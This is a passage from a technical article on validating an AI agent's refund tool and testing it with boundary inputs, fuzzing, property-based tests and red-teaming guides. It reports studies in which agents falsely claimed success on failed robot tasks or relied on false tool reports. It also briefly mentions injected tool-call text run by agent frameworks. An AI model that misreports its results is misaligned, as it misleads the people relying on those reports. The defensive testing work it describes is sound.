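Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, and it ignores any rule that it can't evaluate, for example because the amount is missing. If the only rule permits refunds of up to 100 dollars, Cedar therefore refuses a refund call with no amount. If the developer instead permits all refunds and adds a rule forbidding those above 100 dollars, Cedar ignores the second rule when the amount is missing and allows the call.

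AWS points out that a company can audit such rules separately from the tools and change them without redeploying any tools. The gateway can also protect a tool whose code the shop can't change. But a rule can use only the data the gateway passes to it. That usually includes the caller's identity, but the owner of order 1187 and the amount already refunded are in the shop's database. A rule can also become wrong when the tool changes. If a developer switches the tool from cents to dollars, keeps the parameter's name and forgets to update the gateway, the limit of 10,000 rises from $100 to $10,000.

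For constraints that link several values, such as a start date that must come before an end date, AWS suggests its Automated Reasoning checks. A comparison in the handler is a simpler way to check the order of two dates.

### Database constraints

The database can refuse to store an impossible state, whichever program asks it to:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
  ALTER COLUMN total SET NOT NULL,
  ALTER COLUMN refunded SET NOT NULL,
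  ADD CHECK (refunded BETWEEN 0 AND total);
```

Under this rule, the refunds on an order cannot total less than zero or more than its price. The rule applies to the customers' agent, the staff's tools and engineers' manual corrections. If a handler omitted a check, it would produce an error instead of a wrong balance.

However, the payment happens outside the database. If the handler pays before recording the refund, the constraint can reject the record only after the money has been sent. The handler therefore has to reserve the amount before paying, using the running total described earlier. The constraint also can't distinguish Ana's request from Ben's, because a refund of 42 dollars leaves the row in the same state whoever asked for it.

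### Confirmation by a person

Google advises developers to confirm a call with the user before running it if the call has significant consequences, such as placing an order. This can catch errors that no program can recognise. If Ana has two orders and the model picks the wrong one, both order numbers pass every earlier check, and only Ana knows which mug she meant.

The application should build the confirmation question from the typed values it is about to use, not from the model's description of them. Otherwise the model can describe a call for 42 cents as "refund 42 dollars". After Ana agrees, the application should run the stored call rather than ask the model to write it again, because the second version may differ from the one she approved.

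Confirmation also becomes less useful when it is requested too often. A customer who has to approve every lookup will soon click without reading, so it makes sense to ask only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo. For a large refund, the shop may want a staff member to decide, since a customer's agreement to receive money establishes very little.

### The validated refund handler

Here is `issue_refund` with the checks in place. The amount is in whole cents, and the handler takes the customer's identity from the session:

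```python
class RefundArgs(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(strict=True, extra="forbid", frozen=True)
    order_id: str = Field(pattern="^[1-9][0-9]{0,8}$")
    amount_cents: int = Field(gt=0, le=10_000)

def issue_refund(raw_json, session):
    args = RefundArgs.model_validate_json(raw_json)
    with db.transaction():
        order = db.fetch_one(
            "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE id = %s AND customer_id = %s",
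            (args.order_id, session.customer_id))
        if order is None:
            raise ToolError("no such order on this account")
        reserved = db.execute(
            "UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + %s "
            "WHERE id = %s AND refunded + %s <= total",
            (args.amount_cents, order.id, args.amount_cents))
        if reserved.rowcount == 0:
            raise ToolError("more than this order has left to refund")
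        use_daily_allowance(session.customer_id, args.amount_cents)
        refund = add_pending_refund(order.id, args.amount_cents)
    pay_refund(refund, session)
```

| Code | What it catches |
|---|---|
| `strict=True` | The text "4200", or `true` in place of 1 |
| `extra="forbid"` | An undeclared field, such as `customer_id` |
| `frozen=True` | Later code that tries to change a checked value |
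| `pattern=...` | An empty text, a leading hyphen, "01187", or 10,000 digits |
| `gt=0, le=10_000` | Zero, negative amounts, and refunds above 100 dollars |
| `AND customer_id = %s` | Ben's request for Ana's order |
| The `%s` placeholders | Text that the database might read as SQL |
| `refunded + %s <= total` | Repeated or simultaneous refunds that exceed the price |
| `use_daily_allowance` | Many small refunds on different orders |
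| `add_pending_refund` | A payment that leaves no record |

The handler repeats the gateway's 100-dollar limit on purpose, in case a call reaches it by another route. If the daily allowance is used up, the function raises an error and the transaction cancels the reservation on the order.

`pay_refund` looks up the customer's address, sends the money and marks the refund as paid. If the provider refuses, it releases the reservation. If the provider doesn't answer, it has to leave the reservation in place until the shop knows whether the money went out, because otherwise a second attempt could pay the customer again.

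Copying this pattern into a handwritten check requires care, because Python's `re.match` would accept "1187" followed by a newline. Pydantic matches the final `$` only at the end of the text, but `re.match` also matches it just before a trailing newline.

The handler will still refund the wrong one of Ana's two orders, or 42 cents instead of 42 dollars. If she is due 10 dollars on a 42-dollar order and the model makes the call twice, the handler pays both times because the total of 20 dollars is less than 42. Asking Ana can catch all three errors. The narrower `refund_item` tool prevents the wrong amount and the duplicate refund if the handler also records which items it has refunded.

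### Rejecting or repairing a near miss

A call can narrowly fail these checks. *Postel's Law Is a Liability at the Tool Boundary*, a July 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of a tool that expects the amount 1050, in cents, and the currency "USD", but receives "1,050.00" and "usd" from the model. The handler can reject the call with an explanation, or repair the values and continue.

Repair is in the tradition of Jon Postel's robustness principle, from the early internet, which asks programs to be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) warn against applying the principle too broadly and recommend actively maintaining protocols instead. According to tianpan.co, each tolerated deviation becomes part of the standard in practice because other programs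 come to depend on it.

The post argues that this happens faster with agents. A model reads the results of its own calls, so a sloppy call that succeeds becomes an example for the next one, while a clear error puts the correct format into the conversation. That is plausible within a single conversation. The post also claims, without measurements, that whole fleets of agents learn that a platform is lenient and become sloppier with other tools. This is doubtful for agents that keep nothing between conversations, since a successful call doesn't change the model itself.

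The handler should accept "usd" under Drupal's rule, which is to repair a value only when it has one possible reading. A retry would also be risky, because the model rewrites the whole call and may change a value that was right the first time.

The amount in the post's example is different, because both repairing it and rejecting it can lead to the wrong value. If the intended amount is 1,050 dollars, the correct argument is 105000, in cents. A repair that removes the comma and multiplies by 100 gets this right, but it would fail on "1.050,00" from a European invoice. After a rejection, the model may drop the comma and the decimals and send 1050, which is a valid integer but gives the customer only 10 dollars and 50 cents. A rejection therefore helps only if the error message includes the expected unit as well as the type.

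RFC 9413 concerns protocols that many organisations implement separately over many years. The shop has an easier task because it controls both the tool's declaration and the handler. If the log contains hundreds of repairs of the same kind, the developer can change the declaration so that models stop making the mistake, a fix that both sides of the dispute could accept.

Strict mode keeps many slightly malformed arguments from reaching the handler, but it also removes a sign that the model has misunderstood a parameter. A model that would have written "two or three" has to produce a number instead, and the log records a 2 that looks like any other valid value.

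The worst way to handle malformed arguments is to discard them without returning an error. tianpan.co describes a bug that did this in LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to many models. Because the agent never received an error, it couldn't correct the call, and later requests failed as well.

### What an error message gives away

Google advises developers to return informative errors that the model can use. AWS recommends errors that describe the category of failure but omit internal details such as stack traces, which an attacker can use for further probing. Both recommendations are reasonable, but they conflict when a detail the model could use is also sensitive.

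The shop should assume that the customer can read everything the model can. A model may repeat an error word for word, and a persistent user can probably get it to. This suggests two messages for each failure, one for the model and one for the log:

| Failure | Message to the model | Kept in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Amount is the text "42.00" | "amount_cents must be a whole number of cents, such as 4200 for 42 dollars" | The value as the model wrote it |
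| Order belongs to someone else | "no such order on this account" | That the order exists |
| Amount exceeds what is left | "more than this order has left to refund; ask the customer before trying another amount" | The amount left |
| Customer has reached the daily limit | "a member of staff has to approve this refund" | The limit and the day's total |
| Database error | "the refund failed; do not try again" | The full error |

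The message can include formats and units, since the tool's declaration already contains them. The amount left on Ana's order isn't secret from her, but leaving it out helps prevent unrequested retries like the one that changed 42 dollars to 38. The daily limit is more sensitive, because a fraudster who knows it can stay just below it. Hiding the limit only slows him down, since he can still find it by trying increasing amounts.

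Those attempts leave a record of rejected calls, and AWS recommends an alarm when the rate of validation failures rises. The alarm can't show whether the cause is a fraudster or a new model version that has started to write amounts in dollars, but someone at the shop should investigate in either case.

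## Testing an agent with boundary inputs

An alarm on rejected calls goes off only after customers have run into a problem. The developer can find many of these problems earlier by sending bad values on purpose, in two kinds of test. A *direct test* calls the handler with chosen arguments, without the model, to check whether the code refuses a bad value. A *conversational test* phrases the request as a customer would and lets the model write the call, to check whether the model passes the bad value on.

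### How a polite refusal hides a defect

Take the refund of minus 50 dollars. In the direct test, the handler receives an `amount_cents` of -5000 together with Ana's session. In the conversational test, a simulated Ana writes "refund minus 50 dollars on order 1187". The results can combine in four ways:

| | Model passes the value on | Model refuses or changes the value |
|---|---|---|
| **Handler rejects it** | The shop is safe, whatever the model does | The shop is safe twice over |
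| **Handler accepts it** | A customer can cause the harm today | The defect is there, but the conversation doesn't show it |

The last combination is the most misleading. The model refuses negative amounts but the handler would still accept -5000, so a developer who tests only through the chat wrongly concludes that the agent handles negative amounts. The value could reach the handler after a model update, through unusual wording, or from a second agent that uses the same tool. It could also arrive as ready-made tool-call text, which Ananto and colleagues got all six agent frameworks in their study to run.

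Tests of MCP's software libraries face the same problem, because a client built on one of these libraries may refuse to send a malformed message and so hide a weakness in the server. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by sending raw messages without the library. The Python and TypeScript libraries both passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite, which mainly uses valid inputs, but Sun and colleagues confirmed 13 places where the Python library failed to enforce the specification and 19 in the TypeScript library. For example, the Python library accepted 1001 for a number that must be between 0 and 1.

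The shop's direct tests should likewise send the handler raw JSON. If the test code builds a `RefundArgs` object itself, Pydantic raises its error inside the test, and the developer doesn't find out whether the handler runs that check.

A conversational test can also fail to test the intended input without anyone noticing. The model may read "minus 50" as a figure of speech and send 5000, which the handler rejects because the order cost 42 dollars. The test seems to pass, but no negative number reached the handler. The developer has to check the log to see which arguments arrived. She should also include an ordinary refund in every batch, because an agent that can't call the refund tool passes every test with a bad amount. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 16 issues in which developers had declared or registered a tool incorrectly, so that it existed in the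 code but agents couldn't use it properly.

Direct tests also miss some faults, because a handler can be correct while the agent gives the wrong answer. In one case, a user asked for cancer papers from 2020 and received one from September 2024. The search tool had processed its argument correctly, but its description didn't explain how to search by date. The model therefore put "2020" among the search words, a mistake that only a request in ordinary language could reveal.

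A third kind of test covers the software between the model and the handler. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) replace the model with a *mock*, which returns prepared responses so that every run is the same. The shop can use a mock that always returns a tool call with a refund of -5000 and check that the application passes exactly that value to the handler. This would catch a library that alters arguments on the way.

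### Deciding whether a test passed

Every test needs an *oracle*, a rule that decides whether the test passed. The agent's reply is the most convenient oracle, but it is unreliable. A test that passes when the agent writes that it can't make a refund would pass even if the money had moved.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents deal with a false report. In one experiment, a tool for changing flight reservations reported success but left the reservation unchanged. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation. In another 17, it saw the reservation before it first relied on the report, and in 14 of those 17 it still held to the false report at the end.

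In that experiment the tool misled the agent, but agents also claim success when nothing has misled them. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed the task was complete at the end of 82.1 per cent of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9 per cent. *CodeActionBench* (2026), also on robots, reports false claims in 15.0 to 34.2 per cent of failed attempts across three systems. Judging from camera images whether a robot has finished is harder than reading a refund's status, so the shop should expect lower rates. The rates are still too high for the shop to use the agent's reply as a test oracle.

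A better oracle compares the state of the system before and after the call:

1. Record the orders, the refunds table, the payment provider's log and the outgoing mail.
2. Run the test.
3. Record everything again and compare.

After a valid refund of 42 dollars, the comparison should show one payment of 4,200 cents to Ana, one new row, one receipt and a running total 4,200 higher. After a rejected call, it should show no change except in the error log. The comparison has to cover all orders, because checking only order 1187 would miss a refund on order 1178.

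Testers also need to check that the success condition is false before the agent starts. If an earlier test refunded order 1187, the condition "order 1187 has a refund" is true before the agent does anything. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks for agents, checks each success condition before the agent begins and revises any task whose condition is already true.

Checking the state isn't enough to test whether the agent rejects a value properly, because a handler that crashes may also leave the state unchanged. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes handlers that fail to validate inputs and runtime errors that don't reach the client as proper errors. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of public MCP servers, treats it as a finding when a server answers a malformed message with a stack trace or an internal file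 path instead of a standard error. For the shop, a rejection test passes if the state is unchanged and the error is one of the prepared messages.

### Examples and properties

Most developers start with *example-based tests*, which each pair one input with its required result. The table of boundary inputs for the refund tool lists such tests. They are easy to read and quick to run, but they cover only the values somebody thought of.

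A *property-based test* states a rule that must hold for every input and leaves the choice of inputs to a generator. The best-known early tool is QuickCheck, which Claessen and Hughes published in 2000 for the language Haskell. Python developers mostly use a library called Hypothesis. A useful rule for the shop is that no sequence of calls refunds more than the customer paid:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(-10_000, 10_000), max_size=5))
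def test_never_refunds_more_than_paid(amounts):
    shop = FakeShop(order_total=4200)
    for amount in amounts:
        shop.try_refund("1187", amount)  # a refusal is fine
    assert shop.money_sent() <= 4200
```

Hypothesis generates lists of up to five whole numbers, and the test sends each list to the handler as a series of refunds in cents. Suppose the handler still checks only the maximum:

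```python
if amount_cents > order.total - order.refunded:
    raise ToolError("more than this order has left to refund")
order.refunded += amount_cents
payments.refund(order, amount_cents)
```

The generator might come up with the list 310, -2750, 6600. The fake payment provider refuses negative amounts, but the handler has changed its running total by then:

| Refund requested | Left to refund, by the books | Handler | Provider | Total sent |
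|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 4,200 | Accepts | Pays | 310 |
| -2,750 | 3,890 | Accepts | Refuses | 310 |
| 6,600 | 6,640 | Accepts | Pays | 6,910 |

The shop has now sent 69.10 dollars on an order that cost 42, so the assertion fails. Hypothesis then *shrinks* the failing list, searching for shorter lists and smaller numbers that still break the rule. Here it should end with -1 and 4201, a refund of minus one cent followed by a refund of one cent more than the price, which makes the defect easy to see. The developer didn't need to think of combining a negative refund with a later one, but she did have to let the generator produce negative numbers. With a range that started at 1, the test would have found nothing.

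A handler that refuses every refund satisfies the rule, so the developer needs another rule that a valid refund request on the customer's own order results in exactly one payment of that amount. The test also makes its calls one after another, so it doesn't cover what happens when two arrive at once.

A coding agent can write such tests, as *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) did for Python packages. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes how one such agent sorts test failures. The agent checks whether the failure is reproducible, whether callers can pass the failing input, and whether the property is part of the code's stated behavior. The second check removes many false alarms in ordinary code, where a function's only caller may already exclude negative numbers, for example. An agent's tool is called by a model that strangers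 can influence, so nearly every failing input should be treated as one the caller can pass.

### Comparing two programs

In *differential testing*, the developer gives the same input to two programs that should agree, and any difference points to a fault in at least one of them. The shop could compare how the gateway and the handler interpret a call, or compare an old version of the handler with a new one. This is useful when nobody has written down the required result for each input.

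The results from Sun and colleagues show how much such a comparison can miss. Their method checks each library against the specification, and it found 22 rules about the form of messages that at least one library did not enforce. Six of these gaps were only in the Python library and 11 only in the TypeScript one, so comparing the two libraries could have found those 17. The other five were in both libraries, which accept the same wrong value in those cases, so a comparison shows no difference. Likewise, if the shop's old and new handlers both allow a refund of zero, comparing them will not reveal the problem.

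### Fuzzing and what ToolFuzz found

*Fuzzing* means sending a program large numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs, usually to see whether it crashes. This works on a handler, but random characters don't look much like what a customer would type. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) reports that a well-known conventional fuzzer produced no inputs resembling real use when run on an agent's tool for several hours.

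Whereas AgentFuzz looks for injection flaws, ToolFuzz looks for mistakes and omissions in a tool's documentation. It looks for runtime errors in this order:

1. It fuzzes the tool without the agent and collects arguments that cause an error.
2. It asks a model to call the tool with those arguments, given the documentation. If the model declines, ToolFuzz assumes that the documentation already rules the value out.
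3. It has a model write a natural request that contains the failing value.
4. It gives that request to the agent and records whether the error occurs again.

One of the tools, a map search, accepted only queries of fewer than 100 characters, but its documentation did not mention this limit. The fuzzer found a string of addresses that exceeded the limit, and the agent passed it to the tool.

ToolFuzz tests for wrong answers that cause no error by sending the agent several phrasings of the same request, such as "grocery store near San Jose" and "supermarket near SJ USA". It reports a problem only if the agent's arguments differ, the tool's outputs differ, and a model rates the answer as implausible.

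Milev and colleagues tested 32 tools from LangChain's community collection and 35 that they wrote themselves, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. ToolFuzz tried 3,297 requests in its search for runtime errors, and 999 of them caused one, for a total of 41 distinct errors. Asking GPT-4o for requests likely to break a tool produced 38 distinct errors from 28,824 requests, or 42 from 20,440 when it could also read the tool's source code. ToolFuzz therefore found about as many distinct errors with far fewer requests. In the search for wrong answers, it flagged 1,156 requests. The researchers checked these by hand and found 622 real problems and 534 false alarms, so a developer would have to review nearly two reports for each real problem. The two simpler methods each produced more than a hundred reports, of which only 11 and 15 were real problems.

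The findings also helped to improve the tool descriptions. In a test with file management tools, GPT-4o-mini passed 22 per cent of tasks with the original descriptions and 33 per cent after a model rewrote them using the failing requests as examples. A rewrite without those examples reached 30 to 32 per cent, so rewriting alone accounted for much of the gain.

When ToolFuzz searches for runtime errors, it counts an error as a failure. For the shop, an error is often the required result, and the dangerous handler is the one that accepts -5000 without raising one. To find a bad refund with this search, the developer would have to replace the rule "the tool raised an error" with a comparison of states.

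### Tools for testing MCP servers

MCPGuard targets the libraries beneath the servers, but some of its findings also apply to the servers themselves. Sun and colleagues sent malformed values to 32 public servers written in TypeScript. All 32 accepted two malformed web addresses in the messages that open a connection. When the malformed value was part of a request for data, 15 of the 21 servers that supported the request rejected it. Developers had apparently added checks where a value had an obvious use.

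The method's automated findings also need a lot of filtering. A language model read the libraries' code and flagged 39 possible breaches of the specification's written rules, but only 5 held up on closer review. In one rejected case, the function lacked the required check, but an outer layer of the library performed it.

MCP Fuzzer, an open-source program, tests servers directly, first with realistic values, such as valid timestamps, and then with malformed and hostile ones. Its *Fuzz results* covers over 650 runs on three servers with more than 75 tools in total, and gives an average success rate above 90 per cent. These results come from MCP Fuzzer's own developer, and a success rate is not a count of defects. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a toolkit that combines pattern matching on a server's code with fuzzing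 in a monitored sandbox to report risky capabilities, such as running commands or reading files. This is useful before the shop connects to someone else's server, but it won't reveal that a refund limit has no minimum. None of these programs includes a particular shop's limits on refunds, so the agent's developer has to write that part of the oracle.

### What the testing guides ask for

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, published its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) for people who attack agents to find their weaknesses. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists the guide as a joint work and, like the guide, starts its advice with the threats to test for. It notes that each testing tool it lists addresses only some of those threats.

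*Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, an independent summary of the CSA guide, reports that the guide has 12 categories of threat, from hijacked permissions to agents whose actions leave no trace. The guide divides testing into four phases: preparing scenarios in an isolated environment, running them step by step while capturing logs, ranking the findings by severity, and reporting them with remedies. Several of its steps match the tests in this section. It recommends a direct test, in which testers send commands straight to an agent's control interface with ordinary API tools and observe whether it accepts unauthorised actions. It also recommends pushing a value past a fixed operating limit, and giving ambiguous instructions and recording how the agent resolves them.

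The subtitle of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) calls tool misuse "the test that matters", since an agent can do more damage with an action than with harmful text. *AI Tool and Function Calling Testing*, a checklist from the security firm AppSec Labs, is more specific about how to test permissions. The tester needs two accounts with different rights, a view of the calls the agent makes, and a non-production environment. The tester then steers the agent towards a function that the weaker account shouldn't reach and checks whether the prompt, the routing code or the service behind it stops the call; a rule that exists only in the prompt doesn't count as a safeguard.

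These guides are about attackers, but a test plan for the shop also needs cases where honest customers mistype an amount or forget an order number. One of the guide's suggested measures, the share of attack attempts that succeed, depends on how many times the tester tries.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the developer asks for a refund of minus 50 dollars in 25 conversations, and the model never passes the value on. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the model passed the value on in 5 per cent of conversations, a set of 25 would show no failures about 28 per cent of the time (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28).

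A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. The *Wilson interval* includes each rate *p* for which the observed share is at most *z* standard errors away, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The standard error of a share in *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With no failures, the observed share is zero, so the condition is:

*p* ≤ *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives the upper bound:

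*p* ≤ *z*² / (*n* + *z*²) ≈ 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

For 0 cases in 25 runs, the upper bound is 3.84 / 28.84, or 13.3 per cent. He et al. report the same kind of interval, with an upper bound of 11 per cent for a model with 0 cases in 30 runs.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 13.3% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 3,838 | just under 0.1% |

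At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a shop that processes 10,000 refunds a day would have 100 failures a day, so even 381 clean runs are modest evidence. A single failure widens the range of plausible failure rates considerably. One failure in 25 runs is consistent with any true rate from 0.7 to 19.5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real requests. If all 381 runs use the same sentence, the bound applies only to that sentence, but customers will word their requests differently. Using 381 different wordings once each is better. He and colleagues follow a similar rule, using the Wilson formula only where each reservation, item or customer contributed one run, and another method where some contributed several.

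They also repeated identical cases with the same model. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the runs differed in whether the agent saw the contradicting evidence before it used the false information, only afterwards, or not at all. The same test can therefore pass on one run and fail on another with no change to the agent.

A test of an agent should measure how often the agent fails, so the developer should set the number of runs in advance and count every one. Many development teams instead configure their test systems to retry a failed test, treating occasional failures as noise. If an agent fails one run in five and the system allows three attempts, the test passes 99.2 per cent of the time.

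A deterministic handler doesn't need repeated runs on the same input. Given the same arguments, session and database, it does the same thing each time, so one run with -5000 is enough to show how it handles that value. Further runs are more useful with other inputs. Results that depend on timing, such as those of two refunds that arrive together, do need repeated runs.

### A test plan for the shop

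The plan runs in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system with invented customers and no access to real money. Ana and Ben each have an account and several orders. A fake payment provider records every request, and the developer can set it to refuse a payment or not respond. The fake provider should use the same currency unit as the real one, or the tests will miss errors that confuse dollars with cents. A fake mail service collects the outgoing mail. The log records each argument as the model wrote it and as the handler received it. Every test starts from a fresh copy of the database.

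| Test | Inputs | Runs | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler, examples | The boundary table, converted to cents; Ben's session with Ana's order; an undeclared `customer_id` | 1 each | Required result, and no other change in state |
| Handler, properties | Generated sequences of up to five refunds | 10,000 sequences | Never refunds more than was paid; pays every valid refund once |
| Handler, timing | Two full refunds of one order at once | 1,000 | Exactly one payment each time |
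| Application with a mock model | The same bad calls as in the examples | 1 each | Handler receives the value unchanged and rejects it |
| Conversation, bad requests | Ten requests, such as a negative refund or someone else's order, in 25 wordings each | 250 | No wrong payment |
| Conversation, choices only the model makes | Three kinds of request, in 381 wordings each | 1,143 | No wrong argument |
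| Conversation, ordinary requests | 100 everyday refunds | 100 | No wrong payment, and no clear fall in completed refunds |

The two `email` rows in the boundary table no longer apply, because the validated handler takes the address from the customer's record. The developer can replace them with a call that includes an undeclared `email` argument, which the handler should reject.

The numbers of runs differ because the tests check for different failures. Twenty-five wordings of a bad request are a weak test of the model, but the direct tests have already shown that the handler refuses the value. If one of these conversations still leads to a wrong payment, the developer should look for the fault in the handler or its tests, not just make the prompt's instruction firmer.

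The 381 wordings test for mistakes that the handler can't recognise. The three kinds of request are a refund without an order number when Ana has two orders with mugs, an amount with a decimal comma, and an amount in dollars that the model must convert to cents. A pass is evidence that the error rate for each kind is below 1 per cent on requests like those tested. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, the shop would need 3,838 clean conversations for each kind. The narrower `refund_item` tool takes no amount, so switching to it would remove the last two kinds from the plan and may well cost less than testing them.

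The ordinary requests test for an agent that has become safe by refusing everything, but a small sample gives limited evidence. If the old version completed 90 of 100 refunds and the new one completes 80, the difference is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance, which is a reason to run more conversations before release.

A change to one part of the agent doesn't require every test again:

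- After a change to the handler or the database, the developer reruns the direct tests, the mock-model tests and the ordinary requests. The direct tests take seconds or minutes, so they can run on every change to the code.
- After a change of model, model version or system prompt, she reruns all the conversations. The handler hasn't changed, and its results still stand.
- After a change to the schema or a tool's description, she reruns everything, because the schema affects both what the model writes and what the handler accepts.
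- After an update to the gateway or to a library between the model and the handler, she reruns the mock-model tests and the ordinary requests.

Because a provider may update a model without notice, the shop should also repeat a sample of the conversations every week.

The tester adds each failing input the generator finds, such as -1 followed by 4201, to a permanent list of examples and runs it on every later version. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a framework for testing the security of MCP servers, likewise includes tests that run again after a developer has hardened a server. Shi and colleagues found that a repair can leave a flaw exploitable, so the new test should include close variants of the value that failed, such as -2 or two refunds of minus one cent.
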